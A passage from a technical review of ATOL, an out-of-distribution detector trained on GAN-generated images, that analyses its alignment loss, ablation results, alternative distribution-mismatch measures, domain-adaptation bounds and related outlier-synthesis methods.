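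Zheng's group did not try $\ell_{\text{out}}$, so its effect on detection is unknown. It would probably matter more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. If the comparison set is the 64 real images in a training step, it holds about six images of each CIFAR-10 class. On CIFAR-100, a given class has no image in the set 53% of the time and exactly one 34% of the time. The two forms are identical when there is one image. When there is none, the formula is undefined, so auxiliary images of that class presumably have no alignment loss at that step.

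Khosla and colleagues also scale every embedding to a length of one and divide the similarities by a constant called the temperature. ATOL's published formula does neither, so a network could lower the loss just by making its embeddings longer. Doubling the length of every embedding would raise the similarity in the first example from 2 to 8 and cut the loss from 0.24 to 0.0007, without changing their directions.

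### A gap that the loss can miss

A more serious problem with treating this loss as a measure of the mismatch is that it does not depend on how far the real embeddings, as a group, lie from the auxiliary ones. Adding the same vector $c$ to every real embedding changes every similarity by the same amount, $u \cdot c$, which cancels in the fraction.

The alignment loss can be almost zero even when real and auxiliary images of the same class are far apart, as the horse-and-truck network from earlier shows. Its real horses lie at $(4,3)$, its real trucks at $(-4,3)$ and its auxiliary horses at $(4,-3)$. An auxiliary horse has a similarity of $16-9=7$ to a real horse and $-16-9=-25$ to a real truck. With one real horse and one real truck in the comparison set, the alignment loss is $\log(1+e^{-32})$, or about $1.3\times10^{-14}$, although the real and auxiliary horses are six units apart. The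 inequality from Tang's group gives no useful guarantee here either, because the margin of 4 minus the distance of 6 is negative.

Scaling the embeddings to a length of one would not solve the problem in this example. The loss would be 0.245 and would not change if the auxiliary horses moved to the same point as the real ones.

A low alignment loss does not establish ATOL's transfer condition, which requires the two distributions of embeddings to be nearly the same. The t-SNE plots suggest that the gap between them did shrink on CIFAR-10. This can happen because the network has to lower the loss for many classes and varied images at once, and changes to its weights affect real and auxiliary embeddings together. The formula requires the directions that separate one real class from another to also separate the auxiliary classes, which the shared classifier already encourages, but it does not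 require the gap to shrink.

### The full objective

ATOL's complete training objective combines the real task, the practice task and the alignment:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_{\hat y}(\hat x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\text{OOD}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(\hat x))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}}\big[\ell_{\text{align}}(\hat x,\hat y)\big].$$

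The first term covers ordinary training on real ID images, and the next two cover the practice task. All three train the final classifier and the feature extractor together.

The alignment term acts on the embeddings, so it trains only the feature extractor. It compares auxiliary ID images with real ID images. Auxiliary outliers do not appear in it, even in the denominator, so it does not directly push them away from real ID images. That separation has to come from the first and third terms.

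Zheng and colleagues normally use this objective to fine-tune a network already trained on the real classes, for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 they also trained a network from scratch for 100 epochs, and its FPR95 was 15.29%, close to the fine-tuned network's 14.66%. The method therefore does not seem to require a pretrained network.

### How much weight to give alignment

Alignment improves performance up to a point, then makes it worse. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, from testing the weight $\alpha$.

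| Weight $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.99 | 92.89 | 71.07 | 72.67 |
| 0.1 | 20.02 | 93.43 | 65.99 | 73.44 |
| 1 | 14.11 | 94.17 | 59.89 | 73.99 |
| 5 | 16.28 | 94.17 | 55.38 | 73.98 |
| 10 | 17.08 | 94.57 | 61.82 | 74.58 |

The best weight for detection is 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. The command that Zheng and colleagues published for CIFAR-100 also sets the weight to 5, although their paper gives 1. This probably explains why the main CIFAR-100 result, 55.22%, is close to the figure for a weight of 5 and well below the figure for a weight of 1.

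Accuracy and detection improve together up to a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, in the last row, accuracy is the highest in the table on both benchmarks, but detection is worse than at 5. Better features for the known classes, at least as measured by accuracy, are therefore not enough to explain the pattern.

A smaller mismatch doesn't explain it by itself either, since a weight of 10 should align the data at least as well as a weight of 5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large weight makes early training focus on alignment at the expense of learning to separate ID from OOD data. This fits the objective, where the alignment and outlier terms train the same feature extractor and can conflict.

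### Which layer to align

The alignment loss can use the output of any layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. WRN-40-2 processes an image in three blocks, and the output of the third gives the embedding that the final classifier uses. The table gives FPR95 in per cent and includes the result without alignment for comparison.

| Layer aligned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 31.78 | 72.88 |
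| Second block | 23.43 | 70.04 |
| Third block (penultimate layer) | 13.68 | 55.52 |
| Last layer | 27.11 | 65.12 |
| None | 22.29 | 74.20 |

On CIFAR-10, aligning any layer except the penultimate one is worse than not aligning. On CIFAR-100, aligning any layer helps, but the penultimate layer is again the best by a wide margin. The 13.68% result matches the one for the largest batch size in both FPR95 and AUROC, so it may come from a run with larger batches. The run with standard batches reached 14.21%, which would not change the ranking.

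Zheng and colleagues think that aligning an early layer has too little effect on later layers. That would explain a weak benefit, but not the increase of nine points on CIFAR-10. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which real horses and horse patterns don't necessarily share. Forcing these layers to produce similar outputs for both may damage features the network needs for all photographs.

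They suggest that alignment at the last layer interferes with ordinary classification because real and auxiliary images have such different content. Tang and colleagues gave the same explanation for a similar but much milder pattern in their method. With FedAvg, their accuracy was 86.10% when they aligned a shallow layer, 87.06% for a middle one, 89.26% for a deep one and 87.82% for the last. A late layer just before the output seems to be a good choice for both methods. At that point the network has discarded much of an image's appearance but has not yet reduced the image to class scores.

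### Generators that have never learned from images

Even an untrained generator is of some use to ATOL with alignment, which suggests that alignment does not have to overcome the visual difference between photographs and generated images. The table gives ATOL's FPR95 in per cent with four generators, all with alignment.

| Generator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained DCGAN | 20.78 | 65.69 |
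| Trained DCGAN | 14.66 | 55.52 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | 13.65 | 42.62 |
| BigGAN | 8.61 | 36.72 |

A DCGAN with random weights beats plain MaxLogit by 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on CIFAR-100. It also beats all five earlier GAN methods on both benchmarks, even though they used trained generators. The generated images therefore don't need to be realistic to help, but training the same generator on photographs removes another 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100.

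With FedAvg, Tang's group got higher accuracy when the shared images were made by enlarging small grids of Gaussian noise (87.01%) than when they were real photographs from ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (84.05%). Tang and colleagues think this is probably because the noise classes are easier to separate, and they plotted training accuracy on the shared images to check. Shared classes that a network can't embed consistently make a poor target for alignment, even if the images are realistic.

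In *Noise May Contain Transferable Knowledge*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in heterogeneous domain adaptation, where a classifier for one kind of data, such as images, learns partly from source data of another kind, such as text. Across about 330 tasks, neither the content of the source data nor its categories had much effect on accuracy. In one set of tasks, replacing labelled text with noise from a simple distribution left all seven adaptation methods about as accurate as before.

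Yao and colleagues conclude that the source mainly needs classes that are easy to tell apart (discriminability) and a distribution that the method can bring close to the target's (transferability). ATOL's patterns could have both properties. But the comparison is limited because the methods they tested typically give each kind of data its own feature extractor, while ATOL uses the same one for photographs and patterns. Their classifiers also learned from a few labelled target examples per class and many unlabelled ones, and the goal was accuracy on known classes. A good source for that purpose might still do little to help detect unfamiliar photographs.

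Zheng's group also report no control that uses an untrained generator without alignment. The improvement may therefore show that alignment can overcome a very large visual difference, or that uniform predictions on random patterns help a little even without alignment.

### Random labels

ATOL's results with random labels are even harder to reconcile with the simple account that the mismatch blocks transfer and alignment removes the block. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that random labels leave no class structure to align. Yet on CIFAR-100 this version has an FPR95 of 61.54%, nearly 13 points better than the 74.20% of the version with proper auxiliary classes but no alignment. On CIFAR-10 the two are about equal, at 21.72% with random labels and 22.29% without alignment.

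The explanation may be that random labels, which make a uniform prediction the best one, turn the auxiliary ID images into outliers. The expected cross-entropy for an image is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_k = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) + \log K.$$

This is exactly the outlier-exposure loss plus a constant, so only photographs of the known classes teach the network to be confident.

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) used this effect deliberately. It added web images from outside the known classes and gave each one a new random label in every epoch. Networks trained this way made less confident predictions on OOD inputs and detected them better, even when some of the real training labels were wrong. The random labels had to keep changing because a network can memorise a fixed set of images with fixed labels.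 ATOL generates new images at each step, so its network has no chance to memorise them.

This suggests a different reason why the unaligned version does badly on CIFAR-100. It trains the network to assign confident labels to images that may show nothing recognizable, which is nearly the opposite of what a detector should learn. Random labels remove this effect. Alignment might work by limiting the harm from this effect, since it ties confidence on auxiliary images to features that real members of the class also have.

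Other differences could contribute. The random-label version draws its auxiliary ID codes from a single cluster around zero, the middle of the range on which GANs usually train, so its images may look more like CIFAR photographs than those from ATOL's distant clusters. Lee and colleagues found in two dimensions that outliers near the ID data can be the most useful. A direct test would leave out the auxiliary ID images and train only on photographs and auxiliary outliers. If FPR95 on CIFAR-100 were then near 61%, the unaligned auxiliary classes would be harming detection, and much of the benefit credited to alignment would come from undoing that harm.

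### Why BigGAN helps

BigGAN's advantage over DCGAN could come from a smaller gap between auxiliary and real ID data or from a better range of auxiliary outliers. The table shows FPR95 (%) on CIFAR-100 for each test set, which gives some indication of which explanation is right. These results come from another comparison, whose averages differ slightly from those above.

| Test images | DCGAN | StyleGAN-v2 | BigGAN |
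|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.85 | 69.95 | 54.65 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 13.45 | 17.00 | 43.95 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 51.85 | 16.35 | 7.80 |
| iSUN scenes, resized | 55.80 | 22.75 | 9.60 |
| Textures | 63.10 | 58.55 | 37.45 |
| Places365 scenes | 75.30 | 74.45 | 66.90 |
| Average | 55.06 | 43.18 | 36.72 |

The two sets of resized scenes account for 96% of StyleGAN's average improvement over DCGAN and 82% of BigGAN's. On cropped LSUN scenes, BigGAN is more than 30 points worse than DCGAN. Cropped and resized LSUN images show the same kinds of scene, so the difference must depend heavily on how the images were prepared.

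A smaller ID gap does not predict this pattern. The real and auxiliary ID data are the same in every row of a column, so closer alignment should help fairly broadly and should not make one kind of scene much harder to detect. The pattern is easier to explain if BigGAN's outliers share low-level statistics with resized photographs and DCGAN's share more with cropped ones. Doorenbos and colleagues saw a comparably strong effect when they changed only the resizing of their outliers. If so, a new generator produces different outliers, not just more varied ones.

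On CIFAR-10, BigGAN's improvement is spread more evenly across the test sets. The largest drop in FPR95 is on textures, from 26.05% to 10.25%, and the resized scenes account for only about a quarter of the average improvement. A smaller gap between generated and real data could well contribute here. Cropped scenes again get slightly worse, from 1.45% to 4.60%.

Another experiment confirms that training on more outliers helps. With 64 auxiliary ID images in each step, raising the number of auxiliary outliers from 64 to 256 cut FPR95 from 19.60% to 14.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.26% to 55.03% on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues found similar improvements at other batch sizes whenever they used four outliers per auxiliary ID image instead of one. Raising both numbers from 64 to 256 lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 63.26% to 62.94%. Larger steps mean fewer steps per epoch, so the network still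 sees about the same total number of outliers.

BigGAN's advantage may still come partly from a smaller gap between its generated ID images and the real ones. A good test would use the same generator for the auxiliary ID images and the outliers, and measure the distance between the auxiliary ID embeddings and the real ones. If this distance were no smaller for BigGAN than for DCGAN, BigGAN's outliers would be the more likely explanation. Using BigGAN for the auxiliary ID images and DCGAN for the outliers would be inconclusive, because the network could tell the two sets apart by the traces each generator leaves.

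## Other measures of mismatch and what alignment cannot guarantee

ATOL's contrastive loss can be almost zero while the real and auxiliary ID embeddings lie far apart. Domain adaptation research offers losses that compare the two distributions directly. Domain adaptation usually involves a labelled source domain, such as computer-generated street scenes, and an unlabelled target domain, such as photographs of streets. In ATOL, the auxiliary ID data are the natural source and the real ID data are the target, although both are labelled.

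In the formulas below, $P = \phi_\# P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of real ID embeddings, and $Q = \phi_\# \mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}$ is the distribution of auxiliary ID embeddings.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest loss is the distance between the mean real embedding and the mean generated embedding. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with all the real ones at 0 and the generated ones split evenly between $-3$ and $3$. Both means are 0, so the loss is zero, even though every generated embedding is three units from every real one.

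The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) develop in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compares the averages of many functions of the embedding:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}[f(e)] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}[f(g)]\big).$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only linear functions of limited slope, MMD depends only on the difference in means. A richer set could include a smooth bump centred on 0, whose average is high for the real embeddings in the example and low for the generated ones. In practice, a similarity function called a kernel, $k$, determines the set, and the squared MMD becomes

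$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(e,e')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(e,g)],$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $g$ and $g'$ from $Q$. With the Gaussian kernel $k(e,g) = \exp(-\|e-g\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity in the example is 1 among real embeddings, 0.5 among generated ones and 0.011 between the groups. The squared MMD is therefore 1.48.

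With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two can't separate distributions with the same mean and variance. For example, MMD with this kernel would be zero if the real embeddings were normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 9, since the split embeddings have the same mean and variance.

Despite the Gaussian kernel's guarantee, MMD can be a poor training loss when the kernel is too wide or too narrow. With $\sigma = 30$, the squared MMD in the example is only 0.00007. With $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 1.50, and it would still be 1.50 if the generated embeddings moved to $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so training would barely push them closer to the real ones. Some methods use several widths at once for this reason.

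### Covariance matching

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, match covariances, which describe how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. If $C_P$ and $C_Q$ are the two covariance matrices and $d$ is the number of dimensions, their loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_P - C_Q\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In the example the variances are 0 and 9, so the loss is $81/4 = 20.25$.

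The CORAL loss compares only covariances, which don't depend on where a distribution is centred. In the horse-and-truck network from earlier, the auxiliary embeddings are the real ones moved by six units, so the CORAL loss is zero. Either the CORAL loss or the distance between means can be zero when the other is large, although Sun and Saenko call their loss more powerful than matching means alone. The CORAL loss also depends on scale. Halving the length of every embedding cuts it to a sixteenth, while ATOL's published contrastive loss can fall when embeddings get longer.

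Sun and Saenko compared several measures on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, training on one source and testing on another. Average accuracy over the six pairs varied only slightly, from 70.1% without adaptation to 70.6% with matched means, 71.3% with an MMD loss that uses several kernels, and 72.1% with CORAL. CORAL is still in use. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026), for example, describes it as a simple and lightweight way to align features.

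### A domain classifier

Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell the domains apart, and to train the feature extractor to make that impossible. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) do this in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. If $h$ is the label classifier and $D$ the domain classifier, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{class}}(h,\phi) - \gamma\, L_{\text{domain}}(D,\phi),$$

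where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on source data, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the cross-entropy of the domain classifier and $\gamma$ is a weight. A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes embeddings forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so each training step moves the embeddings in the direction that makes the domains harder to tell apart.

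The error $\epsilon$ of a domain classifier on new examples gives another measure of the mismatch, the proxy distance $2(1-2\epsilon)$. This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly.

The result depends on how flexible the domain classifier is. In the split example, logistic regression does no better than chance. Any slope that improves its predictions at $3$ worsens those at $-3$ by at least as much, so its loss is lowest when it predicts 50% everywhere. The proxy distance is then zero and the feature extractor receives no gradient. A domain classifier with a hidden layer could separate the two groups without error.

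### Wasserstein distance

The formula for the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average move that turns one distribution into the other, is

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(e,g)\sim\pi}\,\|e-g\|.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the two distributions. For two batches of equal size, the best $\pi$ is the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. In the split example, every pair is three units apart, so the distance is 3. This distance falls steadily as the groups approach each other, even where a narrow Gaussian kernel gives almost no gradient.

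The table compares the measures on the split example and on the horse-and-truck network.

| Measure | Generated at $-3$ and $3$, real at 0 | Same shape, six units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 6 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| CORAL loss | 20.25 | 0 |
| Proxy distance, logistic regression | 0 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 3 | 6 |

Only the Gaussian MMD and the Wasserstein distance are positive in both cases.

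### Use in OOD detectors

No published study seems to compare any of these measures with the contrastive loss for matching generated and real ID features in an OOD detector, so it is unknown whether a more direct measure would improve ATOL.

Wang and colleagues' method, DAL, uses the Wasserstein distance for a different purpose. It considers every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the training outliers and trains the network on the worst of them. In practice, it shifts each outlier's embedding in the direction that most increases the outlier-exposure loss, with a penalty for the size of the shift. DAL lowered average FPR95 on the CIFAR benchmarks by 1.99 to 13.46 points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. Wang and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance to the family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence because those measures would limit the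 set to distributions with the same support as the training outliers.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *GOOD* (2025) both generate outliers with diffusion models. *BOOD* aligns real ID images with text by learning features for them in the space that the diffusion model uses for text prompts, so that the model can turn altered features into pictures. *GOOD* skips this step and steers the image generator directly. Neither compares auxiliary ID embeddings with real ones.

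The missing experiment would keep ATOL's data and network, replace only the alignment loss, and report FPR95 and one measure of the remaining gap that none of the tested losses optimises.

### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how much worse a two-class classifier can do on the target than on the source. For every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$,

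$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda^*.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. If the error on the source is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and $\lambda^*$ is 3%, the error on the target is at most 10%.

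The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that attains $\lambda^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Unlike total variation, this divergence does not count differences that have no effect on how often any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. Researchers can also estimate it from unlabelled samples, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the sample size grows.

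The bound adds little for ATOL's known classes, because the error can be measured directly on labelled real ID images. Ben-David and colleagues also bound the error when training on both domains. If the training error gives weight $w$ to the target and $1-w$ to the source, it differs from the target error by at most $(1-w)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda^*)$. Giving real images more weight therefore reduces how much a mismatch can harm classification.

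### Why the bound doesn't cover unknown outliers

The bound also applies to detection if the two classes are "ID" and "OOD". The source is then ATOL's practice task, and the target is a mixture of real ID and real OOD data. But estimating the divergence requires a sample from the target, and estimating $\lambda^*$ also requires labels for that sample. ATOL can't estimate either because it has no real outliers.

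Perfect alignment of the ID data does not guarantee a high AUROC, a small divergence or a small $\lambda^*$. The divergence can stay large if real and auxiliary outliers differ, and $\lambda^*$ can stay large if unfamiliar photographs have the same embeddings as real ID images.

Three requirements carry over: low error on the practice task, similar embeddings in both domains, and a single rule that works for both. ATOL can check the first, and it can check the second for ID data. The rest requires assumptions about the outliers. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory of learnability that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work in every setting. Their results are more favourable for outliers that clearly differ from the known classes in both content and style.

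Alignment can also raise $\lambda^*$. The bound treats the embeddings as fixed, but an alignment loss changes them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, compare classifiers that use the original inputs with the more limited set that uses only the embeddings. Moving to the limited set never raises the divergence and never lowers $\lambda^*$. An algorithm that minimises the source error and the divergence can therefore increase the target error by raising $\lambda^*$, which it does not measure.

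### Classes matched to the wrong classes

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which perfect alignment ruins classification. Adapted to horses and trucks, the example has auxiliary embeddings spread evenly between $-1$ and $0$, with trucks in the lower half and horses in the upper half. Real embeddings are spread evenly between $1$ and $2$, with horses in the lower half and trucks in the upper half. A classifier that answers "horse" between $-0.5$ and $1.5$ makes no errors on either set, so $\lambda^*$ is zero.

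Now the network moves the auxiliary embeddings up by one and the real ones down by one. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all the measures above are zero. But the auxiliary horses share the upper half with the real trucks. Any label for a given embedding is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so the error rates on the two domains always add up to 100%.

The remedy is to match each class separately, as Tang and colleagues do and as the labels in ATOL's contrastive loss encourage.

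Matching the data as a whole also fails when the classes have different proportions. Suppose horses make up 50% of the auxiliary images and 90% of the real ones. If the embeddings match perfectly, a classifier must answer "horse" equally often in both domains, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit for two classes:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2,$$

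which holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the embeddings. The limit is loose, at only 7.3% in this example, but it also covers imperfect alignment.

They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although the experiment did not isolate label proportions from other causes.

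ATOL draws its auxiliary classes in equal proportions, which suits the balanced CIFAR benchmarks. An unbalanced training set would need auxiliary classes in the same proportions as its real classes.

Even with balanced data, class proportions vary by chance from batch to batch. When the images in two random batches of 64 are paired one-to-one, on average about 21% can't be paired within their class if there are ten classes, and about 62% if there are 100. A Wasserstein loss that ignored labels would therefore pair most CIFAR-100 images with the wrong class. This is a good reason for ATOL to use labels with any measure of mismatch.

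### Features collapsed to a point

A feature extractor that gives every image the same embedding brings all these measures to zero. Sun and Saenko address this by training with the classification loss at the same time, since no classifier can separate classes whose embeddings are identical. They chose the weight of the CORAL loss so that the two losses were roughly equal by the end of training.

ATOL's contrastive loss provides some protection against collapse because it also separates different classes. With a comparison set of 64 real images, six of them horses, a complete collapse gives an auxiliary horse image a loss of $\log 64 \approx 4.16$, compared with a minimum of $\log 6 \approx 1.79$.

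Neither remedy prevents a partial collapse to one point per class. The generated and real ID distributions then match exactly and the training losses can be close to zero, but a photograph of a donkey may still be mapped to the same point as the horses.

### Rare real cases left unmatched

An average measure can be small even when the generator misses an entire kind of real image. Suppose 94% of real horses are standing and have embeddings at 0, while 6% are lying down and have embeddings at 10. The generator produces only standing horses, all at 0. The Wasserstein distance is 0.6, the squared Gaussian MMD with $\sigma = 1$ is 0.007, and the best domain classifier is wrong 47% of the time, which gives a proxy distance of 0.12.

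This small mismatch could still raise FPR95 a lot, because the unmatched 6% exceeds the 5% of ID images that the threshold can reject. ATOL's ordinary training on real images reduces this risk, because it teaches the network to recognise horses lying down whether or not the generator produces them.

Johansson and colleagues propose measuring coverage instead of requiring equal densities. If $p$ is the density of real ID embeddings and $q$ that of auxiliary ones, their measure for a small threshold $\epsilon$ is

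$$\int_{q(e)<\epsilon} \max\big(p(e)-q(e),\,0\big)\,de.$$

This measure counts real embeddings only where auxiliary ones are scarce. In the example, it is 6% if we treat each point as a narrow cluster. If the generator made half of its horses lie down, the measure would drop to zero even though the proportions would still be wrong. Johansson and colleagues suggest training on a smoothed version of this measure.

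They tested how much requiring equal distributions hurts performance by removing digits from the target while the source kept all ten. The source still covered the target, so ordinary training on the source should have been enough. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target digits were on photographic backgrounds, which the source lacked, adversarial training helped at first but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

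For detection, however, generated data can cover too much. Auxiliary horses spread evenly from 0 to 20 would cover both kinds of real horse, but they would also train the network to be confident at 15, where there are no real horses but there might be a zebra. Extra coverage does little harm to a classifier of known classes, but it can make a detector accept outliers. The generator therefore needs to produce the rare cases without filling the space around them.

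### Detail lost through alignment

The easiest way to make a network represent generated and real images similarly may be to discard the details that distinguish them. Some of those details may also distinguish known classes from similar unknown ones.

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding separates horses from trucks, and the second records fine stripes. Real horses lie at $(4,0)$. The generator leaves a striped texture, so auxiliary horses lie at $(4,6)$. Zebras, an unknown class, also lie at $(4,6)$. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training photograph has an AUROC of 100% for zebras. If the network aligns the two groups of horses by setting the second coordinate to zero, it still separates horses from trucks perfectly, but the zebras also move to $(4,0)$ and AUROC falls to 50%.

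Johansson and colleagues show that source data may not be enough to determine which detail is safe to discard. In their example, the data fill a square, and the label depends on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. Source points occupy the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points occupy the other two. A network that keeps only the vertical position classifies every point correctly. One that keeps only the horizontal position is also correct on the source, where left always means upper, but wrong on the entire target. Both networks align the domains perfectly, and without target labels there is no evidence for choosing between them. ATOL can avoid this mistake on the real known classes because it has their labels, but it has no real outliers with which to check whether it discards detail needed for detection.

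Johansson and colleagues prove a bound that includes a term for this loss of information. Measuring the term requires target labels, but it is zero if the feature extractor is invertible, meaning that its input can always be recovered from the embedding. They therefore suggest a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to rebuild the image from its embedding and so penalises the feature extractor for discarding detail.

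This remedy conflicts with alignment because an invertible feature extractor preserves the total variation distance between two distributions. If photographs and generated images never coincide, their embeddings can't have the same distribution. A compromise would be to align some coordinates and use the others only for reconstruction, but the detector's score would have to use both sets to benefit from the extra detail.

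It is unclear how much detail alignment removes in practice. In the digit experiments, Johansson and colleagues kept the aligned features fixed and fitted a new classifier with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features had lost little information about the known digits. They did not test unknown classes. For ATOL, a suitable test would be to fit a linear classifier to labelled embeddings of horses and zebras before and after alignment, then compare the accuracy on new images.

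## Detectors that narrow or avoid the gap at its source

ATOL needs alignment only because its network learns the known classes partly from generated images. Most other outlier-synthesis detectors avoid this mismatch in ID features by taking all their ID examples from the real training set and generating only the outliers. These detectors rely on other assumptions, and those that generate images may learn to detect generated images rather than unfamiliar classes.

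### Vectors around real embeddings

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS; Du et al., 2022) fits a Gaussian to the real embeddings of each class, samples vectors from the tails, and trains the network to score them below real embeddings. NPOS (Tao et al.) drops the Gaussian assumption and searches for outliers around real embeddings that have distant neighbours.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted both kinds of outlier. Some VOS outliers seemed to fall inside the clusters of known classes, while NPOS outliers bunched together. Their own method, HamOS, starts halfway between two neighbouring clusters and moves away from both. Let $Z_u$ and $Z_v$ be the real embeddings of two classes, and $d_k(z,Z)$ the distance from a point $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $Z$. HamOS favours points with a high value of

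$$\tfrac12\big(d_k(z,Z_u) + d_k(z,Z_v)\big).$$

The detector samples outliers by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which repeatedly gives the current point a random push and lets it move some distance before recording the next outlier. One run therefore produces outliers at many different distances from the data.

Suppose two tight clusters lie at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$. The value is 5 at the midpoint and 7.07 at $(5,5)$, so sideways movement is attractive. But it is also 5 at the centre of either cluster, since the distances there are 0 and 10. The measure can't distinguish the midpoint from the middle of a known class, so HamOS needs a second rule. It rejects any point where the estimated density of ID embeddings is much higher than at the start. (The published training loss falls as an outlier's class probabilities become more uneven, which is the opposite of the stated aim. It probably lacks a minus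 sign.)

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) finds directions in which the embeddings of a class hardly vary, and creates an outlier by moving a distance $\alpha$ from the class mean along one of them. If the variance in that direction is $\lambda$, the outlier has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $\alpha^2/\lambda$, which measures how far it is from the mean relative to the spread of the class. GCOS chooses $\alpha$ so that this squared distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for held-out real embeddings.

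For a two-dimensional Gaussian class with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, those percentiles are 5.99 and 9.21. Along the narrow direction, the outliers therefore lie 1.22 to 1.52 units from the mean. A real embedding 1.5 units away in the wide direction would be ordinary. GCOS thus places outliers close to the data but outside the region where the data usually lie.

All four methods assume that photographs of unknown classes will be embedded where the synthetic vectors lie. Training on a synthetic vector doesn't directly teach the feature extractor to embed those photographs there, because the vector doesn't pass through the extractor. If the extractor gives dogs the same embeddings as cats, as in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, no vector placed outside the cat cluster will help detect dogs.

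The outliers also seem to account for only part of the benefit. HamOS uses a contrastive loss from CIDER, an earlier method that trains without outliers. In Li and Zhang's comparison, CIDER's average FPR95 is 16.28% on CIFAR-10 and 49.64% on CIFAR-100. HamOS reaches 10.48% and 46.68%, so the outliers probably lower FPR95 by about six points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100.

### Images generated from real embeddings

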